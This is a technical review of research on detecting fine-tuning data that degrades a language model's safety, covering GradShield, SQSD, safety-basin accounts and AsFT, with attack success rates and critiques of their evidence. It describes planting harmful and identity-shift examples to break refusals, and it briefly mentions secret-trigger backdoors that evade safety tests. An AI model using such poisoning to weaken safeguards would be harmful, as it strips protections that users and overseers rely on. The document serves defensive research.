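GradShield then fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the examples below the threshold and tests it again. If the model is still unsafe, GradShield lowers the threshold by refitting the curves to the remaining examples. If the model is safe but no longer good enough at the customer's task, it raises the threshold to keep more data. Each attempt narrows the range of possible thresholds, as in a binary search. After a set number of failures, the company rejects the job.

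Each attempt requires another fine-tuning run, but almost all of Hu and colleagues' experiments needed only one. The procedure also depends heavily on the safety test, which they assume is accurate. They exclude attacks designed to evade it, such as training a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger.

### Results with harmful data mixed in

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 conversations with summaries from the SAMSum dataset, plus 100 harmful examples of one of three kinds. The first kind was harmful requests with full answers, and the second was toxic dialogues that Anthropic had collected while testing its models. The third was identity-shift data, which resembles Qi and colleagues' examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant and contains nothing openly harmful. The ASR here is the share of 100 harmful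 prompts that got a response without a refusal phrase, so it isn't comparable with He and colleagues' figures.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Toxic dialogues | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Adding 100 safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

GradShield is the only defence in the table that did well in all three columns, and it didn't noticeably reduce the model's skill at summarising. Ratings from a GPT-4.1 judge were consistent with the phrase count. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness fell from 4.96 to 1.04 with the harmful answers and from 3.75 to 1.01 with the identity-shift data. When Hu and colleagues replaced the summaries with news classification, school mathematics or science questions, GradShield cut the ASR from at least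 96% to 5% or less. The result also held for three other models.

The paper's claim that GradShield outperforms every baseline is slightly overstated, because adding safety examples worked better against the toxic dialogues. Its claim of an ASR consistently below 6% does not hold when most of the dataset is harmful. Hu and colleagues varied the harmful share of a 1,000-example dataset from 10% to 90%. When the share was 30% or less, one search brought the ASR to 2% or less. At 50%, the ASR was 26% after one search and 1% after two. At 70%, it was 45% after one search and 0% after two. At 90%, it was 97% without a defence, 95% after one search and 25% after two.

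The threshold rule probably explains this, because it treats examples as harmful if their scores fall in the upper tail or in a separate upper group. When nine in ten examples are harmful, most of the scores come from harmful examples, so a cutoff two standard deviations above the mean would miss most of them. I don't think this weakness matters too much in practice if a company can reject a customer whose data is almost entirely harmful.

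### Content filters, and why planted data is easier to find

The two content filters in the table failed on different data. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, caught most of the harmful answers, but ASR was still 53% after it filtered the identity-shift data. OpenAI's Moderation service did badly on the harmful answers but better on the identity-shift data, where ASR was 29%. The identity-shift figures are averages over five runs that varied widely (Llama Guard's standard deviation was 25 points), but both filters clearly let damaging examples through.

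Filters seem to work much better when the harm is explicit. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones at the top. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be below 0.01 for a random one. The table shows the results when they added refusals of toxic prompts to the benign data, as developers often do to make a model safer.

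| Method | Ordinary benign data | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard, another classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gradient similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The gradient method compared training examples only with unsafe references, and it flagged many of the refusals as unsafe because they share prompts and style with the unsafe data. Subtracting similarity to refusals, as He and colleagues do, should help, but the benchmark didn't include such a score.

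A filter can also find most of the unsafe examples without preventing the damage. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted 65 unsafe examples among more than 41,000 benign ones and removed the 100 examples that each method ranked highest. Llama Guard and their gradient method each caught 86% of the planted examples. When Llama-3-8B was retrained without the examples Llama Guard selected, its ASR was 50%, the same as with no filtering. When it was retrained without those the gradient method selected, its ASR was 5%. The test had only 20 prompts, so this is a difference between ten harmful responses and one, but it suggests that the few unsafe examples a filter misses can matter more than how many it catches.

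No method helped much with a different set of 97 planted examples, which came from real conversations with chatbots. The ASR was 93.3% without filtering and between 86.7% and 96.7% with it. Training on the benign conversations alone gave an ASR of 66.7%, so even a filter that found every planted example might have left the model complying with most harmful prompts.

All these tests, including GradShield's, mix known bad data into good data and measure how well a method removes it. This is easier than ranking a dataset in which every example looks harmless. The planted examples come from a different source, and their scores can form a separate group, which GradShield's threshold is designed to find. A wholly benign dataset may have no second group and no obvious place to set a threshold.

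Hu et al. plotted scores for Alpaca, one of their benign datasets, and these were generally lower than the scores for the harmful datasets. Yet training on Alpaca alone weakened the safety of every model Qi et al. tried it on. A developer with only Alpaca to train on needs to know which of its examples do the damage. He et al. tested whether their score could identify such examples, but GradShield's experiments don't address that question.

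## Safety and danger directions in a model's parameters, and drift along them during training

Wang and colleagues designed SQSD to rank the examples in ordinary datasets such as Alpaca, using reference models instead of reference answers. They trained one copy of a chat model on harmful answers and another on safety data, then subtracted the original parameters from each to get two directions in parameter space. SQSD scores an example by comparing the parameter update the example produces with both directions. The researchers also used the directions to track a model through whole fine-tuning runs.

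### Building the directions by subtraction

The idea comes from task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022. A task vector is the list of differences between a model's parameters before and after it trains on some task. Adding several of these vectors to one model can improve it at several tasks at once. With θ₀ for the original chat model, the two directions are

V_danger = θ_harmful − θ₀

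V_safety = θ_safe − θ₀

Wang and colleagues got θ_harmful by fine-tuning the chat model for ten epochs on 3,000 unsafe examples. They did this once with each of two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, so each model has two danger directions.

To get θ_safe, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The pairs came from the PKU-SafeRLHF-10K dataset. They kept the last checkpoint of each harmful run, but for the safety run they picked an earlier one because it gave the safest model. All training used LoRA with rank 8.

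The original model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so V_safety reflects only the effect of extra safety training. Reversing V_safety would not necessarily undo the refusals the model started with.

### Pushing a model along each direction

To check that the directions affect safety, Wang and colleagues moved the original model along each one by varying amounts:

θ(α) = θ₀ + αV

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the copy trained on harmful or safe data, and 0.5 gives a model halfway between. Each of these models answered the harmful questions in a test set called CategoricalHarmfulQA, and another model rated the answers. The average rating is the safety score, and a higher score means a safer model.

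Moving along either danger direction consistently lowered the score in all three models tested: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Moving along the safety direction raised it in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score rose by up to 2.66 points per unit of α in Llama-3.1, compared with 1.01 in Qwen3-8B.

The check partly failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already very safe, with a score above 6, and which DPO didn't make safer. Its score changed predictably only for α between 0 and about 0.6. Wang and colleagues consider this sufficient because SQSD can start inside that range. However, the full vector does not reliably make the model safer.

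The danger result is also less informative than it looks. At α = 1 the model has trained on 3,000 unsafe answers, so its score was almost certain to be low. The check does show that safety falls steadily as α approaches 1. A comparison with a vector from harmless fine-tuning would make this more convincing by showing how much of the fall is specific to harmful data. The model that rates the answers comes from the research group behind BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, so the agreement with the Aegis direction is reassuring.

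### Tracking the drift

The main experiment fine-tuned the chat models on ordinary data and measured how far they moved along each direction. If θ_t is the model after t training steps, its drift is θ_t − θ₀, and the projection of this drift onto a direction is

p(t) = ⟨θ_t − θ₀, V̂⟩

where V̂ is V divided by its own length. The projection is the distance the model has travelled along V, ignoring movement at right angles to it. Suppose a model has two parameters and V_danger = (3, 4), which has length 5, so V̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A drift of (2, 1) has a projection of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A drift of (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

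Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three models on 5,000 examples from Dolly and, separately, on 5,000 from Alpaca. They used a low learning rate to get smooth paths. In all six runs, the projections onto both danger directions rose throughout training while the safety score fell. The models lost much of their safety even though the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero or became only slightly negative.

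Safety usually fell most after the drift had slowed. When Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its projection onto the danger directions rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while its safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, and the score dropped below 1.0. Qwen3-8B showed the same two phases on Alpaca, and so did Llama-2-7B-Chat on both datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed them on Dolly, but its safety declined more evenly on Alpaca.

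Larger datasets led to more drift and more damage. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B's projection onto the BeaverTails danger direction was about 8 and its safety score was 3.8. After 50,000 examples, the projection was about 12 and the score was −0.3. The projection was about 1.5 times as large as after 3,000 examples, but the loss of safety was several times as large.

### Does the drift cause the damage?

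Wang and colleagues conclude that drift along the danger directions causes the loss of safety. The tracking experiment doesn't establish this, because drift and safety loss both grow with training time, as does the model's total distance from its starting point. The comparison of dataset sizes has the same problem, because larger datasets take more training steps. At ten epochs and a batch size of 8, training on 3,000 examples takes 3,750 steps and 50,000 examples takes 62,500.

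Runs of equal length are better evidence. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 Dolly examples that SQSD ranked as high-risk, the ASR was 71.3%. It was 2.6% after the same number of steps on 1,000 low-risk examples. Training time can't explain that difference. But the two sets of examples differ in many ways, and SQSD's ranking also uses the safety direction, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of movement along the danger direction.

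The danger direction may also reflect the effects of supervised fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues built it with supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training they then tracked on Dolly and Alpaca, whereas they built the safety direction with DPO. Two supervised runs might move a model in similar ways regardless of their content, for example by making it more inclined to do whatever the user asks. The danger projection would then rise during any supervised fine-tuning. The flat safety projection is unsurprising, since two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

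Other experiments suggest this concern is justified. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) describes an attempt to make Llama-2-7B less toxic by subtracting a task vector for toxic text. This worked poorly because part of the vector was shared with vectors for unrelated training, such as on physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting only the part unique to toxic text reduced toxicity without harming the model's reasoning or general knowledge.

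Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails examples, then compared the main directions of the resulting parameter changes. The changes from the mathematics problems and the unsafe examples overlapped more with each other than either did with the change that had originally aligned the model. So a danger direction built from BeaverTails probably also contains a good deal of ordinary learning.

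### Why safety holds at first

Wang and colleagues explain the two phases using the safety basin, an idea from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Peng and colleagues added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models. Small changes left the models as safe as before, but beyond a certain size the ASR jumped almost vertically. The safety basin is the region before the jump. By contrast, knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and history declined gradually as the changes grew.

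On this account, fine-tuning does little harm until it moves the model out of the basin. Peng and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 95.4%, and plotted each epoch's checkpoint along the straight line from the original model to the final one. Each epoch moved the model further from the original. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin and its ASR was 0.2%.

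The plot shows where safety broke down, but it doesn't show that this direction was special, because any training run moves from its start to its end. Wang and colleagues' projections are better evidence on this point because their danger directions come from different data than the runs they tracked.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain the slow start differently. They study the directions in which a small parameter change most affects a model's probability of giving safe answers. Their theory assumes that the first updates on a harmless task are almost perpendicular to these directions. But the gradient changes as the model moves, and this can bend the model's path towards the sensitive directions. Under these assumptions, movement into those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, t². Since the loss of safety grows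 with the square of that movement, it grows at least as fast as t⁴, a rate at which doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

This predicts a slow start followed by a rapid fall, as in Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues measured drift that was fastest at the start, which this doesn't predict. The two results may still be compatible, because the danger direction need not be one of the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues found that the overlap between a model's movement and the sensitive directions generally tracked harm under full fine-tuning, but not clearly under LoRA, which Wang and colleagues used in all their tracking runs.

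### Movement away from the alignment direction

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for keeping models safe during fine-tuning, starts from the alignment direction, which is the parameters of a chat model minus those of its base model. This vector differs from Wang and colleagues' safety direction because it covers all the training that turned the base model into an assistant. Yang and colleagues also built a harmful direction from the parameter change that training on harmful data causes.

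They measured how far a model could move along each direction before it became unsafe. The table gives these distances in relative units.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The region of parameters in which a model stays safe, which Yang and colleagues call a narrow safety basin, is much narrower in some directions than in others. How far the parameters move therefore can't predict the damage by itself. Yang and colleagues also found that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel). This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a model can lose its safety while hardly moving along the safety direction.

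Yang and colleagues put more weight on a comparison with random directions, whose cosine with the alignment direction averaged 0.0085. They take the lower cosine for harmful training as a sign that alignment encodes safety. But a formula from Peng and colleagues gives a typical cosine of about 0.00001 for a random direction in a space of 7 billion parameters. Unless the vectors had far fewer entries than the model has parameters, the random baseline is implausibly high, so this comparison is weak evidence.

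AsFT adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ‖ΔW_⊥‖²

where ΔW_⊥ is the part of the parameter change perpendicular to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a news classification task in which 10% of the training examples were harmful. Averaged over five dataset sizes, the share of harmful responses fell from 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 3.2% with the penalty, and accuracy on the task was about the same. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead left the share high at every strength they tried.

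They conclude that the perpendicular movement causes the damage. But almost every possible movement is perpendicular to any one direction, so their penalty restrains the model in nearly all directions, while the alternative hardly restrains it at all. A penalty on the total distance moved would be a fairer comparison. The alignment direction also isn't always safe, because moving backwards along it leads to the base model, which has no safety training. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a harmful update that lay in the leading alignment directions, the model was more harmful than when they kept an equally large part in random directions.

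A variant of AsFT comes closer to testing Wang and colleagues' claim. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers training away from them. In the same news classification test, it lowered the average share of harmful responses from 14.8% to 9.0%, again with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that movement along harmful directions causes some of the damage, though most of the damage remained. The training data contained harmful examples, so the result may not apply to ordinary data. Without those examples, ordinary fine-tuning led to only 2.4% harmful responses, which left little damage to prevent.

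### An experiment that would separate the accounts

In all three accounts, a chat model's parameters can move somewhat before the model becomes unsafe, but the accounts differ on which movement matters. For Wang and colleagues, it is movement along the danger direction. For Yang and colleagues, it is nearly all movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. In the original safety basin account, it is how far the parameters move.

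One test would compare two modified versions of a model, with no further training. For example, a model that became unsafe after fine-tuning on Alpaca might have drifted 10 units in total, with a component of 6 units along the danger direction. Subtracting that component leaves a drift of 8 units, by Pythagoras. Shrinking the whole drift to 80% of its length gives a second model that has also moved 8 units, but with a component of 4.8 units along the danger direction.

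If movement along the danger direction causes the loss of safety, the first model should be much safer than the second. If the total distance moved matters instead, they should be about equally unsafe. AsFT's account also predicts little difference, because almost all the movement in both models is perpendicular to the alignment direction.

The test would need a control for ordinary learning. Subtracting the movement along a direction built from harmless supervised fine-tuning, such as training on mathematics, should restore less safety than subtracting the danger part. The test should also measure the models' skill at the new task. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the leading alignment directions from a model trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, the model became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. If the same happened here, subtracting the danger part would amount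 to undoing the fine-tuning.

Repeating the subtraction one layer at a time would also be worthwhile. Guo and colleagues copied activations between a safe model and the same model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and found that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused or complied. A projection that adds up movement across the whole model could miss a small but decisive change in that layer.

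## Computing a risk score from one example's update

Wang and colleagues used the danger and safety directions to follow whole fine-tuning runs. Their risk score, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), applies the same measurement to a single example. They take the update that one training step on the example would cause, measure how far it points along the danger direction, and subtract how far it points along the safety direction, so a higher score means a riskier example.

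### From an example to a score

SQSD works with LoRA, so it first has to turn a step on the two thin matrices into a change in the full weight matrix. One gradient step on example z changes A by ΔA = −η∇_A L(z) and B by ΔB = −η∇_B L(z). The product of the two goes from B₀A₀ to (B₀ + ΔB)(A₀ + ΔA), a change of

B₀ΔA + ΔB A₀ + ΔB ΔA

The last term contains the learning rate twice, so it is tiny, and Wang and colleagues drop it:

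ΔW(z) ≈ B₀ΔA + ΔB A₀

If the matrices were single numbers, with B₀ = 0.5, A₀ = 2, ΔA = −0.01 and ΔB = 0.02, the approximate change would be 0.035 and the exact change would be 0.0348. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) writes out the same step in full, including the LoRA scaling constant that multiplies all three terms. SQSD can omit that constant and the learning rate because it later divides each update by its own length.

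This LoRA update differs from the one full fine-tuning would make. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) shows that on the first step, when B is zero, the LoRA step is proportional to the full step multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀, which keeps only the part within the r directions that A₀ spans. According to *AltLoRA* (2025), a LoRA step approximates a full step only when the combined change from A and B happens to be close to the full gradient.

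A model has many weight matrices, which Wang and colleagues call modules. If LoRA covers the seven main ones in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, there are 224. For module m, the score is

SQSD_m(z) = ⟨u_m, V̂_danger,m⟩ − ⟨u_m, V̂_safety,m⟩, where u_m = ΔW_m(z)/‖ΔW_m(z)‖

V̂_danger,m and V̂_safety,m are module m's parts of the two directions, each divided by its own length. The example's final score is the sum over all modules.

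Suppose a model has one module with two parameters. Its danger direction is (0.8, 0.6) and its safety direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Two examples produce the updates below.

| Update | Along danger | Along safety | Raw difference | Length of update | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.16 | 1.26 |
| (10, 9) | 13.4 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 13.45 | 0.91 |

The second example has three times the raw difference, mostly because its update is four times as long. Dividing by length gives the first example the larger difference. The second update is still slightly more aligned with the danger direction (0.996 against 0.949 after normalising), but it also points a little towards safety, while the first points away from it.

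Normalising each module separately makes a module that the example hardly changes count as much as the one it changes most, and it gives the final layer no extra weight despite that layer's influence on refusals. Wang and colleagues compare their method only with a version without normalisation, so their results don't show whether dividing the whole update by a single length would work better.

### What the score has to do with loss

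Wang and colleagues justify SQSD with a first-order Taylor approximation, but unlike the influence estimates, SQSD has no separate test answers. The derivation looks at the loss on the training example itself, and asks how it differs between the starting model θ_ref and some other model θ_target:

L(z; θ_target) ≈ L(z; θ_ref) + g(z)·(θ_target − θ_ref)

One step on z takes the starting model to θ' = θ_ref − ηg(z), so g(z) equals −(θ' − θ_ref)/η. Substituting this and rearranging gives

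(θ' − θ_ref)·(θ_target − θ_ref) ≈ η[L(z; θ_ref) − L(z; θ_target)]

The left side is the dot product of the example's update with the direction from the starting model to the target. The right side is positive when the target model gives the response a higher probability than the starting model does.

Now write this once with the harm-trained model θ_danger as the target and once with the safety-trained model θ_safety, and subtract. If both use the same starting model and nothing is normalised, the starting model's loss cancels:

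raw difference ≈ η[L(z; θ_safety) − L(z; θ_danger)]

An example therefore scores high when its response is more probable under the harm-trained model than under the safety-trained one. For example, a ten-token response might have an average loss of 2.0 per token under the safety-trained model and 1.8 under the harm-trained model. The total difference is 2, so the whole response is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable under the harm-trained model. The formula does not require harmful content, so the response could be a recipe.

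If the danger direction partly reflects the effects of supervised fine-tuning in general, ordinary direct answers may also become more probable under the harm-trained model and score as risky.

The loss difference is easier to compute than the projections that approximate it. A developer who has both trained models could run each example through them and subtract the losses, without computing gradients. Unfortunately, Wang and colleagues don't include this baseline, which would show whether the gradients add anything.

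### Where the equality breaks down

The approximation is reliable only for models close to the starting point, and the two target models are thousands of training steps away, so it can get both the size and the sign of the change in loss wrong. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and an example's loss is ½(θ − 1)². Training starts at θ = 0, where the slope is −1, and the target model is at θ = 3. The approximation predicts that the loss will fall by 3, but it rises from 0.5 to 2 because the path to the target passes the minimum at θ = 1 and climbs the other side.

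Normalising also breaks the equality. Dividing by the length of the update multiplies each example's loss difference by a different number, so two examples can swap ranks, as they do in the table above. SQSD also divides the danger and safety directions by their own lengths, so the starting model's loss cancels only if those lengths are equal.

The third problem is that SQSD computes its two projections at different starting points, neither of which is the original chat model. The two starting losses therefore differ and can't cancel. The directions also don't lead to the intended models, since adding V_danger produces the harm-trained model only when starting from the original chat model.

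Wang and colleagues defined SQSD with plain gradient descent but fine-tuned with AdamW, which rescales the gradient. This adds a further mismatch, as it does for TracIn. AdamW and the older Adam both divide a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this turns a gradient of (3, 1) into roughly (1, 1). *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding training data that improves a chosen skill, deals with the mismatch by scoring examples with the Adam update instead of the raw gradient. It gets the running averages from a short warm-up run on 5% of the data.

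The derivation explains the idea behind SQSD well, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores rank examples correctly, so the ranking has to be tested in experiments.

### Choosing the starting points

Safety falls unevenly as a model drifts, so Wang and colleagues expect the gradient to be most informative at points where safety is changing fast. They look for these points using what they call directional sensitivity, the change in the safety score per unit of movement along a direction.

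For the safety direction, the candidates lie on the straight line θ₀ + αV_safety. The sensitivity at α is the slope between two nearby points:

DS(α) = [Safety(α + 0.1) − Safety(α − 0.1)] / 0.2

If the safety score is 4.0 at α = 0.3 and 4.5 at α = 0.5, the sensitivity at α = 0.4 is 2.5. That is close to the real figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose safety projection starts at α = 0.4. For Qwen3-8B, the safety score changed most steeply at α = 0.2.

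For the danger direction, the candidates are checkpoints from a pilot run, in which the chat model trains on ordinary data from Dolly or Alpaca. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 150 steps and compared each with the next:

DS(t) = [Safety(t + 150) − Safety(t)] / [p(t + 150) − p(t)]

Here p(t) is the projection of the model's drift onto the danger direction. If the safety score falls from 3.0 to 2.7 while the projection rises from 6.0 to 6.1, the sensitivity is −0.3 / 0.1 = −3. The checkpoint with the most negative value is the most sensitive.

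I suspect this formula favours late checkpoints partly because the drift slows during training. That shrinks the denominator, so a small random dip in the safety score can look like high sensitivity. The checkpoint for Qwen3-8B came from step 5,850 of about 6,250, by which time the model had probably lost most of its safety. The danger half of the score therefore describes how an example would move an already damaged model. GradShield's scores stopped working on a model that had already trained on harmful data. SQSD may be less affected because it compares updates with a fixed direction, whereas GradShield computes its safety gradient on the damaged model.

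Wang and colleagues usually took the most sensitive checkpoint, but in a few settings they chose a lower-ranked one because its scores predicted the damage better. For the safety runs, one appendix of their paper lists checkpoint 9,000 for Qwen3-8B and 7,000 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and another lists the reverse. The mismatch is probably a slip, but it matters to anyone trying to reproduce the scores.

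### The cost before the first score

SQSD needs three training runs on a model before it can score anything:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 harmful answers for ten epochs, or 3,750 steps, produces the danger direction.
2. DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, for 7,000 to 9,000 steps depending on the model, produces the safety direction.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples for ten epochs, or 6,250 steps, produces the starting point for the danger projection.

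That comes to at least 17,000 steps, nearly three times as many as Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune on 5,000 examples. The search for starting points adds a safety test for each of about 41 checkpoints and for each value of α. Each test requires generating and rating answers to a full set of harmful prompts. After that, each training example needs two gradients, one at each starting point.

A developer does the three runs only once per model, so the compute they add per example falls as the dataset grows. The pilot run can use a different dataset from the one being scored. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wang and colleagues scored Alpaca using checkpoints trained on Dolly.

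Scores based on reference answers take much less compute to set up. Bi-directional anchoring needs only the gradients of a few dozen answers on the original model. Reddy and colleagues also rank examples by gradient similarity to unsafe responses, without training any auxiliary model. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, or about 33 per second per GPU. SQSD's preparation might be worthwhile for a company that fine-tunes one model many times. For a single fine-tuning job on a few thousand examples, the preparation would take more compute than the job itself.

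### Why short responses have large gradients

SQSD normalises its updates because raw gradients are much larger for short responses. One reason is that the loss is averaged over the response's tokens, so a few hard-to-predict tokens raise it more when the response is short. The first token is hard to predict because a response can open in many ways and there are no earlier words in it to narrow the options. In a short response, the end marker is also hard to predict, because the model was trained mostly on longer responses and gives a low probability to ending so early.

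Suppose the first token and an unexpected ending each have a loss of 6, and every other token has a loss of 1. A five-token response that ends unexpectedly has an average loss of (6 + 6 + 3)/5 = 3.0. In a fifty-token response, the ending is expected and also has a loss of 1, so the average is (6 + 49)/50 = 1.1. Wang and colleagues found that shorter responses in Dolly also tended to have higher losses. Responses of 4 to 9 tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while those of 40 to 49 tokens, and the longest ones, mostly had losses between 1 and 4.

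The gradients of different tokens also partly cancel when the training program averages them. If every token's gradient had the same length and they were all at right angles to each other, the average over N tokens would be 1/√N as long as each one, so averaging a hundred tokens would cut the gradient's length to a tenth. Real gradients don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a theoretical result of the same form, in which the gradient's length falls as a power of the response's length. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports a consistent negative correlation between gradient length and response length at checkpoints throughout a fine-tuning run of Llama-2-7B.

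Xia and colleagues found that raw dot products strongly favoured short examples, and that models trained on the resulting selection performed markedly worse. They switched to cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors.

Normalising may not remove the bias completely. It changes an update's length but not its direction, and in a three-token response the hard first token and the surprising ending still largely determine the direction. According to *TRIM* (2025), the examples that LESS selected for a mathematics test averaged 323 tokens, compared with 446 for a method that works token by token. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which builds on LESS's scores, also identifies response length as a possible source of bias. Neither result concerns safety,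 but SQSD normalises in a similar way and could have the same weakness.

This matters because short responses are not the most dangerous. Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by response length alone and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000. ASR showed no consistent relationship with length, and the group with the shortest responses, with an average length of 3, had the lowest ASR, at 1.82%.

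### A dispute over gradient size

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion from the same dataset in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They measured the length of the gradient on each Dolly example and fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples at a time. The table gives the ASR on 520 harmful prompts, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
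|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The large-gradient examples were mostly short, and many were classification tasks. In the 10,000 Dolly examples that Bach and colleagues examined, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the large-gradient group, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the group with the smallest gradients. They think the large-gradient examples do damage because a chat model has learned to give full answers, so training on terse ones reverses part of its chat training and moves it back towards the base model.

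The models' outputs give some support for this, since they moved closer to the base model's after training on the large-gradient examples than after training on the middle ones. A more direct check is less convincing. Bach and colleagues compared individual gradients with the direction from the chat model back to the base model, and found a slightly higher cosine similarity for large-gradient examples in parts of the final layer (0.119 against 0.104 in one set of Qwen2.5 weights). But training moves parameters against the gradient, so by the paper's own definitions, a higher similarity means a step further away from the base model, the opposite of the proposed explanation.

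The practical results, which come from a filter for training data, are harder to dismiss. The filter discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of each training batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. Models were trained on four tasks in turn, starting with Dolly. For Qwen2.5, the average attack success rate was 10.2% with the filter, 31.1% with a random 20% of the data and 36.7% with all of it. For Llama-3.1, the rates were 18.3%, 31.9% and 44.2%. The filter needs no harmful or safe reference data and no auxiliary models, and it increases training time by about half.

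Bach and colleagues also claim that damage rises steadily with gradient size, but the evidence is weaker at the lower end. They compared small and medium gradients only in the four-task experiment, where the ASR for Qwen2.5 was 8.4% with small gradients and 10.2% (standard deviation 7.1 points) with medium ones.

They argue that the trouble comes from the examples themselves and not just the size of the steps, because limiting the size of the gradient (clipping) helped very little. At the best setting, it lowered the ASR for Qwen2.5 from 36.7% to 31.2%. I don't think this test can settle the question, because AdamW already rescales each gradient by its recent size, so shrinking all the gradients by a similar factor hardly changes the steps.

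The two teams agree that the largest gradients in Dolly tend to come from short responses, but disagree about what those responses do to safety. Differences between their experiments may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used a different model from Bach and colleagues, trained it for ten epochs instead of three, and had a more extreme shortest group. After ten epochs on answers a few words long, a model may also reply to harmful requests in a few words, which leaves little for Llama Guard to flag. A low ASR would then reflect short answers more than intact refusals. Neither paper reports the length of the models' answers to harmful prompts, which would help to test this.

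That can't be the whole explanation, though. When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly by SQSD without normalising, the top group had an average response length of 12 tokens, about the same as Bach and colleagues' large-gradient group. The top group's ASR was 13.1%, while the middle-ranked group's was 41.3%. Self-Inf-N, one of the baselines Wang and colleagues compare with SQSD, also relies on gradient size. On the present evidence, a large gradient is a useful warning sign in only some training set-ups.

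### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues tested each part of SQSD by leaving it out and ranking the Dolly examples again. They took five groups of 1,000 examples, from S1 with the highest scores to S5 with the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. The S1–S5 gap is the ASR after training on S1 minus the ASR after training on S5.

| Version | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S1–S5 gap (points) |
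|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SQSD | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% | 68.72 |
| Without normalising | 13.09% | 31.64% | 41.27% | 16.91% | 0.55% | 12.54 |
| Danger direction only | 68.36% | 21.27% | 5.82% | 16.36% | 3.82% | 64.54 |
| Safety direction only | 27.09% | 12.00% | 12.36% | 9.45% | 6.18% | 20.91 |
| Insensitive starting point | 38.36% | 28.00% | 10.00% | 10.91% | 1.09% | 37.27 |

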